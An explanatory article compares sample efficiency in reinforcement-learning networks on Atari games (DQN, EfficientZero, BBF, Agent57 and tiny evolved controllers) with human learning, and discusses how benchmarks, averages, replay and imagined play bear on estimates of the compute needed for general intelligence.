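# Sample efficiency in neural networks and the human brain, and what small game-playing networks imply about the compute for general intelligence

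## The four quantities being compared

Sample efficiency measures how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. People seem to need little. A newcomer to a simple video game usually plays passably within minutes, while the neural networks that first mastered such games in the 2010s needed weeks or more of continuous play. That gap has narrowed since 2021. A network with a few million adjustable numbers can now match a human tester's score on many games for the Atari 2600 console after two hours of play. The human brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. If each synapse is treated as equivalent to one adjustable number, as it often is, the network is tens of millions of times smaller than the brain.

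Some writers argue that general intelligence, the ability to learn and do the range of intellectual tasks that people can, may need much less computation than the brain's number of synapses suggests. They reason that a network far smaller than a brain learns these games about as fast as a person does, so the brain's size is a poor guide to the hardware that learning requires.

The inference involves four quantities: data, network size, arithmetic and, when the brain is included, energy. A learner can use little of one while using a lot of another.

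### A network that learns Pong

Pong is electronic table tennis. Each player slides a paddle up and down and tries to get a ball past the other player. The final margin lies between −21 and 21 (Fan, 2021, *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*).

A neural network that plays Pong is a long formula that turns numbers describing the screen into a number for each possible move. Each layer of the network multiplies its incoming numbers by stored weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing every negative result with zero. The weights are called parameters, and training adjusts them. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes EfficientZero, the first program to beat the human tester's average on a set of Atari games with two hours of play. Its input is 110,592 numbers, from four recent frames that are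 each shrunk to 96 by 96 pixels with three colour values per pixel. Adding up the parameters in the layers listed in the paper gives roughly three million, or about six million with some parts that are used only during training.

Training starts from random parameters, so the paddle at first moves about aimlessly. The programmer defines a loss L, a single number that grows as the network's outputs get worse. Calculus gives the slope of L with respect to each parameter θ, and the training program shifts every parameter a little way downhill:

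θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ

where η sets the size of the shift. Gradient training is this update, repeated many times. EfficientZero makes 120,000 of them per game.

Reinforcement learning is the family of methods for training a network when nobody has marked the right move on each frame. The learner observes the screen, acts, and receives a reward, which in Pong is +1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost. It then adjusts its policy, the rule that turns what it observes into moves, to raise the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards weighted less. In EfficientZero the weight falls by about 1.2 per cent per step, so a point that comes 100 steps later (just under seven seconds) counts for about 30 per cent of its value. Rewards like these carry little information, because a whole rally of moves yields only one number. Their timing can also be hard to predict. Ye and colleagues give the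 example of a paddle that stands still while the ball approaches, where anyone can foresee the lost point but it is hard to say at exactly which step it will come.

### Samples, parameters, operations, energy

In a game, the samples are environment steps. One step is an action and the observation that follows it. In the usual Atari setting, the program holds each action for four video frames, so there are fifteen steps per second of play. The number of parameters measures the size of the network. Operations are single additions or multiplications of real numbers, usually counted in FLOP, while FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. Training compute is the total number of operations used for learning, excluding those the finished network uses to pick each move. Energy is what the hardware uses to perform the operations. It depends on the machine as well as the program, because a less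 efficient chip uses more electricity for the same operations.

Parameters and operations need to be counted separately, because a network can use the same weight many times. EfficientZero's first layer has only 3,456 weights, but the program applies them at 2,304 positions across the image, which takes about 8 million multiplications. A later layer that carries information from step to step has about 2.2 million weights and uses each of them once, so it does less than a third of the arithmetic with about 600 times as many weights.

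The gap between samples and operations is much wider. EfficientZero stores its two hours of play and learns from the recording repeatedly, a practice known as replay. Each of its 120,000 updates draws 256 recorded steps. That makes about 31 million draws from 100,000 steps, so each step is used about 300 times on average. Before each move, the program also simulates 50 continuations with its learned model of the game, which, like replay, adds operations but no samples.

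*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) presented an earlier program, SimPLe, which trains a world model, a learned predictor of what follows an action, and then practises inside the predictions. Over a full run, it makes 15.2 million moves in the imagined game and about 100,000 in the real one. The world model takes around 32 milliseconds per frame, much longer than the 0.4 milliseconds the Atari emulator takes per step. It has about 74 million parameters, some 25 times as many as EfficientZero. Both programs learn from two hours of real play, but SimPLe scores far lower on the same games.

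People disagree about whether imagined practice should count as data. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who expects general intelligence to need little compute, argues that it matters when comparing machines with people. AlphaZero, a board-game program, trained on 40 million games against itself. Byrnes would still consider that number important even if someone showed that only 100 of the games needed a real board and the rest could have happened "in its head". He adds that people replaying a memory mostly aren't attending to the world, so human replay replaces fresh data rather than adding to it. An engineer with a slow robot and a fast computer should clearly minimize real steps, but for comparisons with brains it seems safer to report both real and imagined steps.

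Energy figures for these experiments are scarce, but training times give a rough idea of energy use. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) compares three programs learning the game Breakout from the same amount of play on the same type of graphics card. They took 17, 27 and 75 hours. If the card drew about the same power in each case, the slowest program used more than four times as much energy as the fastest for the same number of samples.

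### Three meanings of sample efficiency

The number of samples also depends on when the counting starts. In the strictest sense, sample efficiency concerns learning a task starting from random parameters, where every step of experience counts. EfficientZero's two hours of Pong are an example.

In a looser sense, sample efficiency concerns learning a task after pretraining on other or broader data. Schwarzer, Rajkumar and colleagues (2021), in *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, first trained networks on 3 million recorded steps of each game, without the rewards. The recordings came from another program at various stages of learning that game. The networks then played the usual 100,000 steps themselves. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the human tester scores 1, the median score across games was 0.679, compared with 0.343 for the same design without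 pretraining. Both results are listed as using 100,000 steps, although the pretrained network had seen 31 times as much of the game. Larger networks performed poorly when trained from scratch but outperformed smaller ones after pretraining.

Human learning nearly always belongs under this heading. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, after about seventeen years of seeing, moving and watching traffic. Byrnes accepts that comparing thirty hours of driving practice with a self-driving company's data is "apples-and-oranges", but he maintains that no existing algorithm could learn from eighteen years of varied experience and then learn to drive in thirty hours. The human Atari tester is also an adult with decades of experience, while EfficientZero starts from random weights.

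The phrase can also mean adapting within a single session, with every parameter fixed. In an example from the LessWrong essay that Byrnes was answering, a language model reads the documentation of an unfamiliar programming interface and can often use the interface correctly straight away. Only the network's temporary internal values change, and they are lost when the session ends. The sample here is one document, which is enough because the model was pretrained on trillions of words.

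### Atari 100k and the human-normalised score

Most of the evidence on fast-learning game networks comes from one benchmark, Atari 100k, which Kaiser and colleagues introduced with SimPLe. The learner trains separately on each of 26 games for 100,000 environment steps, which is 400,000 video frames, or 1.85 hours at 60 frames a second. Researchers then average the trained program's score over repeated plays of that game; Schwarzer and colleagues, for instance, used 100 plays for each of 10 training runs. The rules limit only the number of samples, so participants may use a network of any size and any amount of computation. A good result on Atari 100k is therefore evidence about how much data learning requires, but very little evidence about how much compute it requires.

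Kaiser and colleagues included only Atari games on which SimPLe or Rainbow, a strong standard method, beat random play within 100,000 steps. An average over these 26 games therefore probably overstates how well the learners would do on Atari as a whole. Settings also differ between studies. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) points out that EfficientZero altered the standard configuration of the games. The benchmark is still used, for example in *From Observations to Events* (2026).

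Raw scores differ wildly between games, so researchers convert them:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

A program that plays at random scores 0, and one that equals the human tester scores 1. In Pong, random play loses by 20.7 points on average, the tester wins by 14.6 and EfficientZero wins by 20.1. EfficientZero's score is therefore (20.1 + 20.7) / (14.6 + 20.7) = 40.8 / 35.3, or about 1.16. The raw scores in the table come from Ye and colleagues, and the last column is calculated from them with the formula.

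| Game | Random | Human tester | EfficientZero | Human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 414.1 | 14.32 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.1 | 1.16 |
| Q*bert | 163.9 | 13,455.0 | 13,781.9 | 1.02 |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571.3 | 96.7 | 0.001 |

The human reference scores in the formula come from professional game testers who had practised each game for about two hours, according to *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021). Human world records have a median of 44 on the same scale. Fan argues from this sort of gap that calling a score above 1 "superhuman" is misleading, and that seems right, because a score of 1 only matches a competent person who has briefly practised the game.

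Games also differ in how far a player can outscore the tester. The highest possible normalised score in Pong is about 1.18, because the winning margin cannot exceed 21, whereas a good Breakout player can score many times the tester's total. The choice of average therefore matters. EfficientZero's mean over the 26 games is 1.943, nearly twice the human level, but Breakout and Demon Attack alone account for over 40 per cent of the summed scores. Its median is 1.090. The program beats the tester on 14 games and trails on 12, several of them by a wide margin.

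The median has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't reflect how bad the bad games are. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of all runs, ranked by score. A rough version, which leaves out EfficientZero's six worst and six best games, gives about 1.05. That fits with *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), which puts EfficientZero's interquartile mean at 1.0 or more. If EfficientZero had scored zero on all 12 games where it trails the tester, its mean would fall only from 1.94 to 1.85 and its median would not change, but its interquartile mean would fall to about 0.89, below the human level.

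The choice between mean and median can also change how programs rank. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* lists scores that put one program, IRIS, ahead of another, TWM, by the mean (1.05 to 0.96) but well behind it by the median (0.29 to 0.51). VISR, a pretrained program in Schwarzer and colleagues' comparison, has a mean of 1.281 and a median of 0.095. Its mean alone would put it above the human tester, although on half the games it barely improves on random play.

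Two training runs of the same program can also end with quite different scores by chance. Agarwal and colleagues trained five programs 100 times each on all 26 games and measured how much the reported median would vary if a laboratory had done only a few of those runs. A reliable estimate of the median took 50 to 100 runs, but most published results rest on three or five. The interquartile mean needed far fewer. EfficientZero's figures come from three runs, so the difference between its median of 1.09 and the tester's 1 should be given very little weight.

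## How many hours of play machines and people need to learn an Atari game

In 2015 the AI laboratory DeepMind published DQN, a neural network that learned dozens of Atari games from only the pixels and the score. It played 200 million frames of each game, or about 925 hours, while the professional testers it was compared with had practised for about two hours. On the 26 games that later became Atari 100k, Ye and colleagues put DQN's mean human-normalised score at 2.20 and its median at 0.959. This means it did about as well as the tester on a typical game after more than five weeks of continuous play.

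DQN learns a number Q(s, a) for each situation s and action a. This is the future reward it can expect if it takes action a now and plays well afterwards. For each recorded step, training moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward that followed, s′ is the next situation, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts the future. The target contains the network's own estimate for the next situation, so a reward affects the estimates for earlier situations only gradually, one step back at a time. At first most of these estimates are wrong, which is one reason why DQN needs so much play.

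Frostbite became the best-known illustration of the gap. The player builds an igloo by jumping between drifting ice floes, adding a block with each landing on fresh ice, and must get inside the finished igloo before the temperature falls to zero. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman and colleagues (2017) pointed out that DQN scored less than a tenth of the tester's total on this game after roughly 500 times as much play. A person can work out what the igloo is for within minutes, but DQN can't learn anything about the reward for finishing it until it has earned that reward by chance.

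### How EfficientZero learns

The first gains after DQN were modest. With two hours of play, SimPLe reached a median score of 0.144, and a version of the older program Rainbow that was tuned to learn more from each recording reached 0.204. SPR, which also trains its network to predict its own representations of the next few frames, reached 0.415. EfficientZero reached 1.090 in 2021.

EfficientZero builds on MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and Atari games without being given the rules. The online explainer *EfficientZero: How It Works* describes it as "MuZero plus SPR", which is roughly accurate.

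In the program's world model, one network compresses the last four frames into a hidden state of 2,304 numbers. A second network takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the next hidden state, without generating an image of the future frame. Small networks estimate three things from any hidden state: the rewards just ahead, the probability of choosing each move, and the value, or total reward the program can expect from then on.

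Before each move, the program runs 50 simulations with this model. A simulation starts from the present state, follows moves through the futures explored so far, and adds one new predicted state at the end. The result is a branching tree of possible futures. At each branch, the simulation takes the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + 1.25 · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average result of earlier simulations that took move a, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. P(a) is the probability that the network gives the move, n(a) is how often simulations have tried it, and N is how often they have tried any move from that position. (The published formula has one more term, which stays close to zero over 50 simulations.)

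Suppose 16 simulations have already passed through a position in Pong. Twelve moved the paddle up, which has Q = 0.5 and P = 0.5, so that move's total is 0.5 + 0.19 = 0.69. Three kept the paddle still, which has Q = 0.4 and P = 0.3, so that move's total is 0.4 + 0.38 = 0.78. The next simulation therefore keeps the paddle still. That move has a slightly lower Q so far, but an average over three tries is unreliable. After 50 simulations, the share of visits each move received is usually a better policy than the network's first guess, and training moves the network's guess towards that share.

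All of this depends on an accurate world model, but MuZero trains its model only on rewards, values and policies, which amount to a few numbers per step. Ye and colleagues added a self-supervised consistency loss, a training signal that comes from the frames themselves. The program predicts the hidden state that should follow a move. When the real frame arrives one step later, the first network turns it into a hidden state too. The loss grows as the two states diverge, and it covers predictions up to five steps ahead. Each step of play then supplies hundreds of numbers to learn from, whether or not the program scores.

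A network could make prediction trivial by mapping every frame to the same hidden state. The training procedure discourages this by treating the state computed from the real frame as a fixed target and adjusting only the prediction. A constant state would also be useless for estimating rewards. To check what the hidden states contained, Ye and colleagues froze the trained networks and trained a separate decoder to turn the states back into pictures. The decoder could recover the basic content of frames from predicted states when the networks had been trained with the consistency loss, but could recover only the current frame when they had been trained without it.

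It is difficult to predict exactly when a reward will come, so EfficientZero predicts the value prefix, the discounted sum of the rewards over the next few steps, instead of the reward at each step. Ye and colleagues tested this on 100,000 recorded steps of Pong. A network that predicted single rewards fitted its training data better than one that predicted the value prefix, but it had a much larger error five steps ahead on held-out data.

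The program also re-analyses its stored play. Early recordings contain clumsy moves, along with value estimates from a network that has since improved. Each time training draws on a recording, the program repeats the tree search at the stored positions with a recent version of the network. MuZero already did this, but Ye and colleagues changed the target for the value, z, to

z = u₀ + γu₁ + … + γˡ⁻¹uₗ₋₁ + γˡv

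where the u's are the recorded rewards and v is the value that a new search finds l steps later. For a fresh recording, l is 5. It then drops by one for every 30,000 updates of age, to a minimum of 1, because rewards that followed from old, bad moves are a poor guide to what the current policy would earn. In a test on the driving game Up'n Down, this off-policy correction cut the average error of the targets from 0.657 to 0.569.

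Ye and colleagues then removed each addition in turn and retrained on all 26 games. They also ran MuZero with the same settings.

| Version | Mean | Median | Pong score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full EfficientZero | 1.943 | 1.090 | 20.1 |
| Without the off-policy correction | 1.475 | 0.836 | 19.5 |
| Without the value prefix | 1.482 | 0.552 | 16.8 |
| Without the consistency loss | 0.881 | 0.340 | −1.5 |
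| MuZero | 0.562 | 0.227 | −6.7 |

The consistency loss clearly matters most. Results for single games are much noisier. Removing the value prefix raised the score on Crazy Climber from about 84,000 to 106,000. Three runs of the full program on Asterix ended at about 15,000, 18,000 and 43,000 points.

The mean of 1.943 and the median of 1.090 come from the abstract and results table of the paper's final version. One paragraph of that version still gives a mean of 1.904 and a median of 1.160, which seem to be left over from an earlier version. *EfficientZero: How It Works* also gives the median as 116 per cent.

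Ye and colleagues report that training EfficientZero took seven hours per game on four graphics cards (GPUs), compared with 12 hours on 64 of Google's TPU chips for the original MuZero. EfficientZero needed about as much play as the tester had, but took more than three times as long in real time.

### The same level without search

Two years later, *Bigger, Better, Faster* presented BBF, which reached an interquartile mean above 1.0 without searching or practising in a world model. BBF descends from DQN and learns Q-values in much the same way, but its network is far larger, with 15 layers that are each four times their usual width. Size alone doesn't help, though. When the researchers enlarged the network of BBF's predecessor, SR-SPR, its scores collapsed.

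A large network with only two hours of data tends to overfit to its earliest experience, when it was still playing badly. BBF counters this by partly resetting the network after every 40,000 updates. The training program replaces the weights in the final layers with random values and moves those in the earlier layers halfway towards random values. It keeps the recording of past play, so the network relearns the game from a longer recording each time and retains less of what it learned from its first attempts.

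The resets also let BBF train more on the same play. DQN makes one update for every four steps, whereas BBF makes eight updates for every step, or 800,000 over two hours of play. After each reset, BBF's targets add up the rewards from ten steps before relying on the network's own estimate. Over the next 10,000 updates, BBF shortens this to three steps, because longer targets speed up learning but leave larger errors in the end.

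BBF took ten hours per game on half of an A100, a data-centre graphics card. Its developers found that EfficientZero took 8.5 hours on four cards and about 512 processor cores, and they said BBF used at most a quarter as much GPU time. Like EfficientZero, BBF trains its network to predict its own future hidden states, and it performs substantially worse without that prediction task. A learner evidently doesn't need tree search to match the tester's average on these games, but predicting future states seems to help a great deal.

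To check whether they had simply tuned BBF to the 26 games, its designers tested it on 29 others. Its design choices generally helped even more there, although the games were harder and the scores lower. They also ran all 55 games with "sticky actions", where the emulator repeats the previous action a quarter of the time. After two hours of play, BBF roughly matched DQN after 256 hours.

### Results since 2024

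*EfficientZero V2* (2024) extends the search to continuous control, such as moving a simulated robot's joints, where there are too many possible actions to try them all. The program samples a limited set of actions and spends most of its simulations on the promising ones. The same design improved the Atari results to a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29 after two hours of play.

*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) tested whether BBF can use still more parameters by comparing two ways of making it about five times larger. One version widened the network, and the other, MeanQ-BBF, trained five separate copies and averaged their Q-values so that their errors partly cancelled out. To save compute, all versions made two updates per step instead of eight. The interquartile mean was 0.84 for ordinary BBF, 0.72 for the widened version and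 0.96 for the five copies.

The widened network therefore did worse than the original while using 14 times as much GPU time. The five copies did better than the original. They used about eight times as much GPU time because every copy has to evaluate the training targets of all the others. Feigenbaum and colleagues ran each version five times per game and call the improvement modest. MeanQ-BBF beat ordinary BBF on only 15 of the 26 games. Both versions scored below an interquartile mean of 1.0, which BBF had passed in 2023 with eight updates per step.

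*NASDAQ* (2026), which adds learned predictions of the game's dynamics to Q-learning, reports a mean of 0.93. Its comparison table gives 1.25 for DreamerV3, a 2023 program that practises inside a learned world model. Both are far below EfficientZero V2's 2.43. It's hard to say which program leads, because the papers report different averages and the programs use very different amounts of compute. None of these 2026 results is a jump like the one in 2021.

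Researchers working on harder games still use far more play. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) uses 200 million frames per game on a set of games chosen to be challenging, the same number per game that DQN used in 2015.

### What the averages hide

EfficientZero V2 beats the tester on 15 of the 26 games, one more than EfficientZero did, so most of the improvement in its mean came from games where the program was already ahead or where it still trails. It fails badly on Private Eye, a detective game in which the player drives around a city looking for clues and stolen goods. Rewards in that game are far apart, so a program that tries moves more or less at random will rarely find one.

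EfficientZero closed the gap on average, but on Frostbite, the game that made the gap famous, its human-normalised score is also about as low as DQN's was, although it used 500 times less play. It scores 296 points, compared with 4,335 for the tester and 65 for random play, which gives a normalised score of 0.05. SPR is much weaker on average but scores 0.41 on Frostbite and slightly beats the tester on Kangaroo, where EfficientZero reaches only 0.23.

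A score can be misleading even on a game that looks half-solved. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the tester averages 29.6 points. EfficientZero scored 21.8 in all three of its runs, and got the same score with each of its three additions removed. It had probably just learned to keep walking forward, since a program that was learning to dodge cars would be unlikely to get the same score every time. *NASDAQ* lists a score of 0 for DreamerV3 on the same game.

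Counting these failures understates the problem, because the benchmark had already left out most of the games that are hard to explore. Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) argue in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* that a 100,000-step budget encourages researchers to concentrate on games that are easy to explore. They doubt that a program can learn some of the others from scratch in so little play.

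The first program to beat the human reference score on all 57 games of the standard Atari set was DeepMind's Agent57, in 2020. It adds a reward for novelty to the reward from the game:

r = r(game) + β · r(novelty)

The higher β is, the more the program explores new situations instead of playing for points. Agent57 learns 32 policies with different values of β and different discounts on future reward, and a controller picks among them based on their recent scores. It needed 78 billion frames, or about 361,000 hours (41 years) of continuous play, to beat the human score on every game.

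Kapturowski and colleagues cut this to 390 million frames with a successor called MEME. MEME uses each recording to train all 32 of its policies, whereas Agent57 uses it to train only the policy that produced it. MEME also reuses recordings more often and has a deeper network. The reduction in frames ranged from 9-fold on Road Runner to 721-fold on Skiing, with a median of 35-fold.

Even so, 390 million frames is about 1,800 hours, or 75 days of continuous play. The slowest game sets both totals, and many games took far less. How much play a machine needs depends heavily on whether it has to match people on average or on every game. Two hours is enough to match them on average across the 26 easier games, but MEME needed about 900 times as much to match them on all 57.

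### How good the human players were

The human scores date from DeepMind's 2015 work on DQN. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses them for all 26 games, as nearly everyone does. The human tester played on the same emulator as DQN, with the sound off. Each score is an average over about 20 plays of at most five minutes each.

The longer time limit probably helps the newer programs. Ye and colleagues let a single play run for up to 108,000 frames, or half an hour. Having six times as long allows a much higher score in a game that a good player can keep going indefinitely. The extra time makes no difference in Pong, which ends when one side reaches 21 points.

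The testers were also much better at some games than at others. In Breakout, the tester averaged 30.5 points, although clearing a single wall of bricks is worth 432. In Boxing, the tester won by 12 points on average, and a knockout takes 100. These are modest scores, whereas scoring 69,571 points in Private Eye requires understanding the game. A human-normalised score of 1 can therefore mean weak play in one game and strong play in another. Some of the most impressive machine results, such as EfficientZero's 14 times the human level in Breakout, come from games where the human score was low.

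The human baseline gives one score per game, measured after practice, so it doesn't show whether the tester needed two hours to get that good or only ten minutes. The scale also puts zero at random play, and an adult who has played other video games starts well above zero. To compare how fast people and programs learn, researchers would need the human score at several points during practice, preferably from many people. The usual claim that EfficientZero learns these games as fast as a person means only that it plays about as well on average after the same amount of practice.

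### Do imagined and replayed games count?

Byrnes thinks that even this claim overstates the machine's sample efficiency. He also gives the example of a person who has never seen chess, plays against a computer for 15 minutes until the rules are clear, and then sits in a chair for 8,000 years playing chess mentally. That person would be very good at chess "after 15 minutes of play", and Byrnes suggested that EfficientZero is good at Atari in the same sense.

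EfficientZero's published settings give a rough count of the steps it predicts while planning. With 50 simulations before each of 100,000 real moves, the program predicts 5 million steps. Training also draws about 31 million recorded steps, and re-analyzing each with one new search would add about 1.5 billion predicted steps. That is 15,000 predicted steps for every real one, and the total equals more than three years of Pong at normal speed. The true figure is probably several times higher, because each draw also covers the five steps that follow. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *misc questions about efficientzero* describes the result as an insect-sized brain that does superhuman amounts of planning.

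Most of these steps, however, belong to short looks ahead from positions that really occurred, rather than to complete games, and they overlap heavily. They resemble a chess player considering replies before a move more than 8,000 years of mental chess. Real and imagined play also alternate throughout training, which matters because a world model can't learn a rule from imagined play if the rule has never come up in real play. If the first 15 minutes of chess didn't include an en passant capture, mental practice would never reveal that the move exists, but a later game against a real opponent could.

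BBF is a better test of the objection because it has no imagined play. The table below adds up what each learner did with its experience on one game. The figures for DQN assume its standard batch of 32 steps per update.

| Learner | Real steps | Updates | Average uses of each real step | Imagined steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 50 million | 12.5 million | 8 | none |
| EfficientZero | 100,000 | 120,000 | about 300 | at least 1.5 billion |
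| BBF | 100,000 | 800,000 | about 256 | none |
| Human tester | about 108,000 | unknown | unknown | unknown |

BBF does about as well as EfficientZero on the interquartile mean, so billions of imagined steps can't be necessary for that result. Heavy replay may be necessary, since both programs go over each real step hundreds of times. But replay doesn't simply make up for the missing hours of play. BBF replays about 26 million recorded steps in total, while DQN replays 400 million and makes over 15 times as many updates. BBF thus uses less new play and less replay in total than DQN, although each of its updates takes more compute because its network is bigger. Byrnes's objection is strong against treating EfficientZero's two hours as all of its practice, but much weaker as an explanation of how programs caught up with the tester.

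Some people who replied to Byrnes said the distinction doesn't matter. They argued that if machines can learn from imagined games and people can't, that counts as an advantage for machines. Byrnes agrees for anyone who only wants a high Atari score from little play, but he uses sample efficiency as a clue to how a learning algorithm works.

The brain also replays experience during sleep and rest, when the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, reactivates patterns of activity from recent events. People who play a lot of Tetris see falling blocks in their dreams, and solutions sometimes come to mind after a break from a problem. People may therefore get much more practice than they notice, in which case the tester's two hours of play are as incomplete a measure of practice as EfficientZero's.

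Byrnes doubts that much replay happens unnoticed. His hunch is that the hippocampus broadcasts a replayed memory so widely across the brain that the person would be conscious of it. If so, replay would take up waking attention or dreaming time, and a tester who practised a game for two hours and was scored soon afterwards could have done very little of it. To match BBF's 26 million draws at the game's normal speed, a person would need about 470 hours of replay. Brains may replay memories faster than real time, but they would have to do so hundreds of times faster to fit that much into an evening.

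## How small a network can play a simple game

DQN needs about 500 times as much play as EfficientZero, but their networks are similar in size. DQN's five-layer network has about 1.7 million parameters, and EfficientZero's has about three million.

The input is the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. The first three layers are convolutional, like EfficientZero's first layer, so they slide small filters across the image. Each filter in the first layer covers 8 by 8 pixels in all four frames, so it has 8 × 8 × 4 = 256 weights, and the layer's 32 filters have 8,192. Each filter moves four pixels at a time, which gives it 20 × 20 positions in the image. The third layer outputs a 7 by 7 grid with 64 numbers at each point, or 3,136 numbers. A fully connected layer links each of these to each of 512 units, and the last layer turns the 512 results into one Q-value per move. The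 table gives the count for Pong, which has six moves.

| Layer | Weights | Multiplications per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 32 filters of 8 × 8 × 4 | 8,192 | 3,276,800 |
| 64 filters of 4 × 4 × 32 | 32,768 | 2,654,208 |
| 64 filters of 3 × 3 × 64 | 36,864 | 1,806,336 |
| Fully connected, 3,136 × 512 | 1,605,632 | 1,605,632 |
| Output, 512 × 6 | 3,072 | 3,072 |
| Total | 1,686,528 | 9,346,048 |

Each filter and unit also has a constant that the network adds to its result, which brings the total to 1,687,206 parameters.

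The fully connected layer has 95 per cent of the weights, which has more to do with the network's design than with Pong. If the filters had reduced the image to a 4 by 4 grid instead of 7 by 7, the layer would be two thirds smaller. A parameter count therefore shows that a network of that size is enough to play a game, but a far smaller one may also be enough.

Most of EfficientZero's weights are also in a single layer, which has 2.2 million and helps to predict upcoming rewards. The part that reads the screen has roughly 300,000, and the part that predicts the next hidden state has only about 110,000. MuZero predicts the next hidden state with 16 residual blocks, which are pairs of convolutional layers with a shortcut around them. Ye and colleagues cut this to one block and made the layers narrower. They found "no capability issue" with much smaller networks, but only for learning from limited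 data. MuZero's extra layers may well be useful with more play.

### Six neurons and a dictionary of images

In *Playing Atari with Six Neurons*, Cuccu, Togelius and Cudré-Mauroux (2018) shrank the network much further by splitting the task in two. An encoder turns the screen into a short list of ones and zeros, and a network of 6 to 18 neurons uses that list to choose a move.

The encoder keeps a dictionary of images, which starts empty. It shrinks each screen to 70 by 80 grey pixels, finds the most similar dictionary image, writes a 1 for that image and subtracts the image from the screen, setting any negative pixels to zero. It repeats this with what is left of the screen until little remains or it has used the maximum number of images. All the other dictionary images get a 0.

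Between rounds of play, the encoder processes a sample of recent screens. If encoding leaves out too much of a screen, the encoder adds the missing part to its dictionary as a new image. In Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid to light up its cubes, the first dictionary image in one run was the opening screen. Later images showed lit cubes, the player's character and an enemy.

The controller has one neuron per joystick action and no hidden layers. Each neuron takes in the code, the previous outputs of all the neurons and a constant, each multiplied by a weight. The controller makes the move whose neuron has the highest output. With 6 neurons and a typical dictionary of 40 images, the controller has 6 × (40 + 6 + 1) = 282 weights.

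The program finds these weights by evolution, without calculating gradients. It keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over all possible sets of weights, draws 18 to 42 sets from it and plays the game five times with each. It then moves the centre of the distribution, μ, towards the sets that scored best:

μ ← μ + η · Σ uₖzₖ

Here zₖ is the scaled difference between the k-th set and the centre, uₖ is larger for sets that rank higher, and η sets the size of the move. A similar rule adjusts the spread of the distribution. When the dictionary gains an image, every neuron gains a new weight, which starts at zero so that the controller at first plays as before.

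Cuccu and colleagues compared their scores with those of HyperNEAT and OpenAI ES, two earlier evolutionary methods whose networks have about 906,000 and 436,000 connections.

| Game | Neurons | Tiny controller | HyperNEAT | OpenAI ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demon Attack | 6 | 325 | 3,590 | 1,166.5 |
| Fishing Derby | 18 | −10 | −49 | −49 |
| Frostbite | 18 | 300 | 2,260 | 370 |
| Kangaroo | 18 | 1,200 | 800 | 11,200 |
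| Name This Game | 6 | 920 | 6,742 | 4,503 |
| Phoenix | 8 | 4,600 | 1,762 | 4,041 |
| Q*bert | 6 | 1,250 | 695 | 147.5 |
| Seaquest | 18 | 320 | 716 | 1,390 |
| Space Invaders | 6 | 830 | 1,251 | 678.5 |
| Time Pilot | 10 | 4,600 | 7,340 | 4,970 |

The tiny controllers beat both rivals on three games and trailed both on five. None of the three played well. A score of 1,250 in Q*bert is only 0.08 on the human-normalised scale. But the experiment also limited the controllers' scores by stopping every play after 200 moves, or about 17 seconds of game time, and longer plays usually score more. Cuccu and colleagues left out games with 3D perspective to keep the encoder simple, and narrowed the list further because of limited hardware.

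A tiny network can still need a lot of play to learn a game. Over 100 generations, the candidate networks played up to 4.2 million moves, or 97 hours of game time. Even with the smallest population, the maximum was about 42 hours, more than 20 times the Atari 100k budget.

The headline number also leaves out the encoder. Each dictionary image has 5,600 pixels, so 40 of them make 224,000 stored numbers, about 800 times as many as the controller's 282 weights. Cuccu and colleagues answer that the encoder uses only basic linear operations and can't meaningfully contribute to the decisions, so the decisions themselves must be simple. That seems right for choosing moves, but much of the difficulty of a video game lies in getting from pixels to something like "enemy here", and DQN's 1.7 million parameters do that too. A fair comparison therefore sets about 224,000 numbers against DQN's 1.7 million.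 The total is still more than seven times smaller than DQN's, but the controller plays much worse than DQN.

### Asteroids with 3,000 parameters

Khamesian and Malek (2021), in *Hybrid Self-Attention NEAT*, reduced the whole program, including the part that reads the screen, to about 3,000 parameters. The program cuts the screen into overlapping patches of 10 by 10 pixels and scores each patch's importance by how it relates to the others. The controller receives only the positions of the ten most important patches. The scoring multiplies each patch's 300 colour values and a constant by two matrices with four columns each, which requires (300 + 1) × 4 × 2 = 2,408 parameters. The remaining few hundred are connections in the controller. NEAT, the evolutionary method that produces the controller, starts with very small networks and adds neurons and connections as well as changing weights.

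In Asteroids, the player steers a spaceship and shoots at drifting rocks and flying saucers. The evolved program averaged 1,832 points over 100 plays, compared with 1,014 for random play and 13,157 for an expert human, which gives it a human-normalised score of 0.07. Its scores varied by about 750 points from play to play, so many of its plays were probably no better than an average random one. Its normalised scores were higher in Space Invaders (0.31) and Berzerk (0.37), but only 0.07 in Seaquest. The program played all four games better than random play on average, but was far from mastering any of them.

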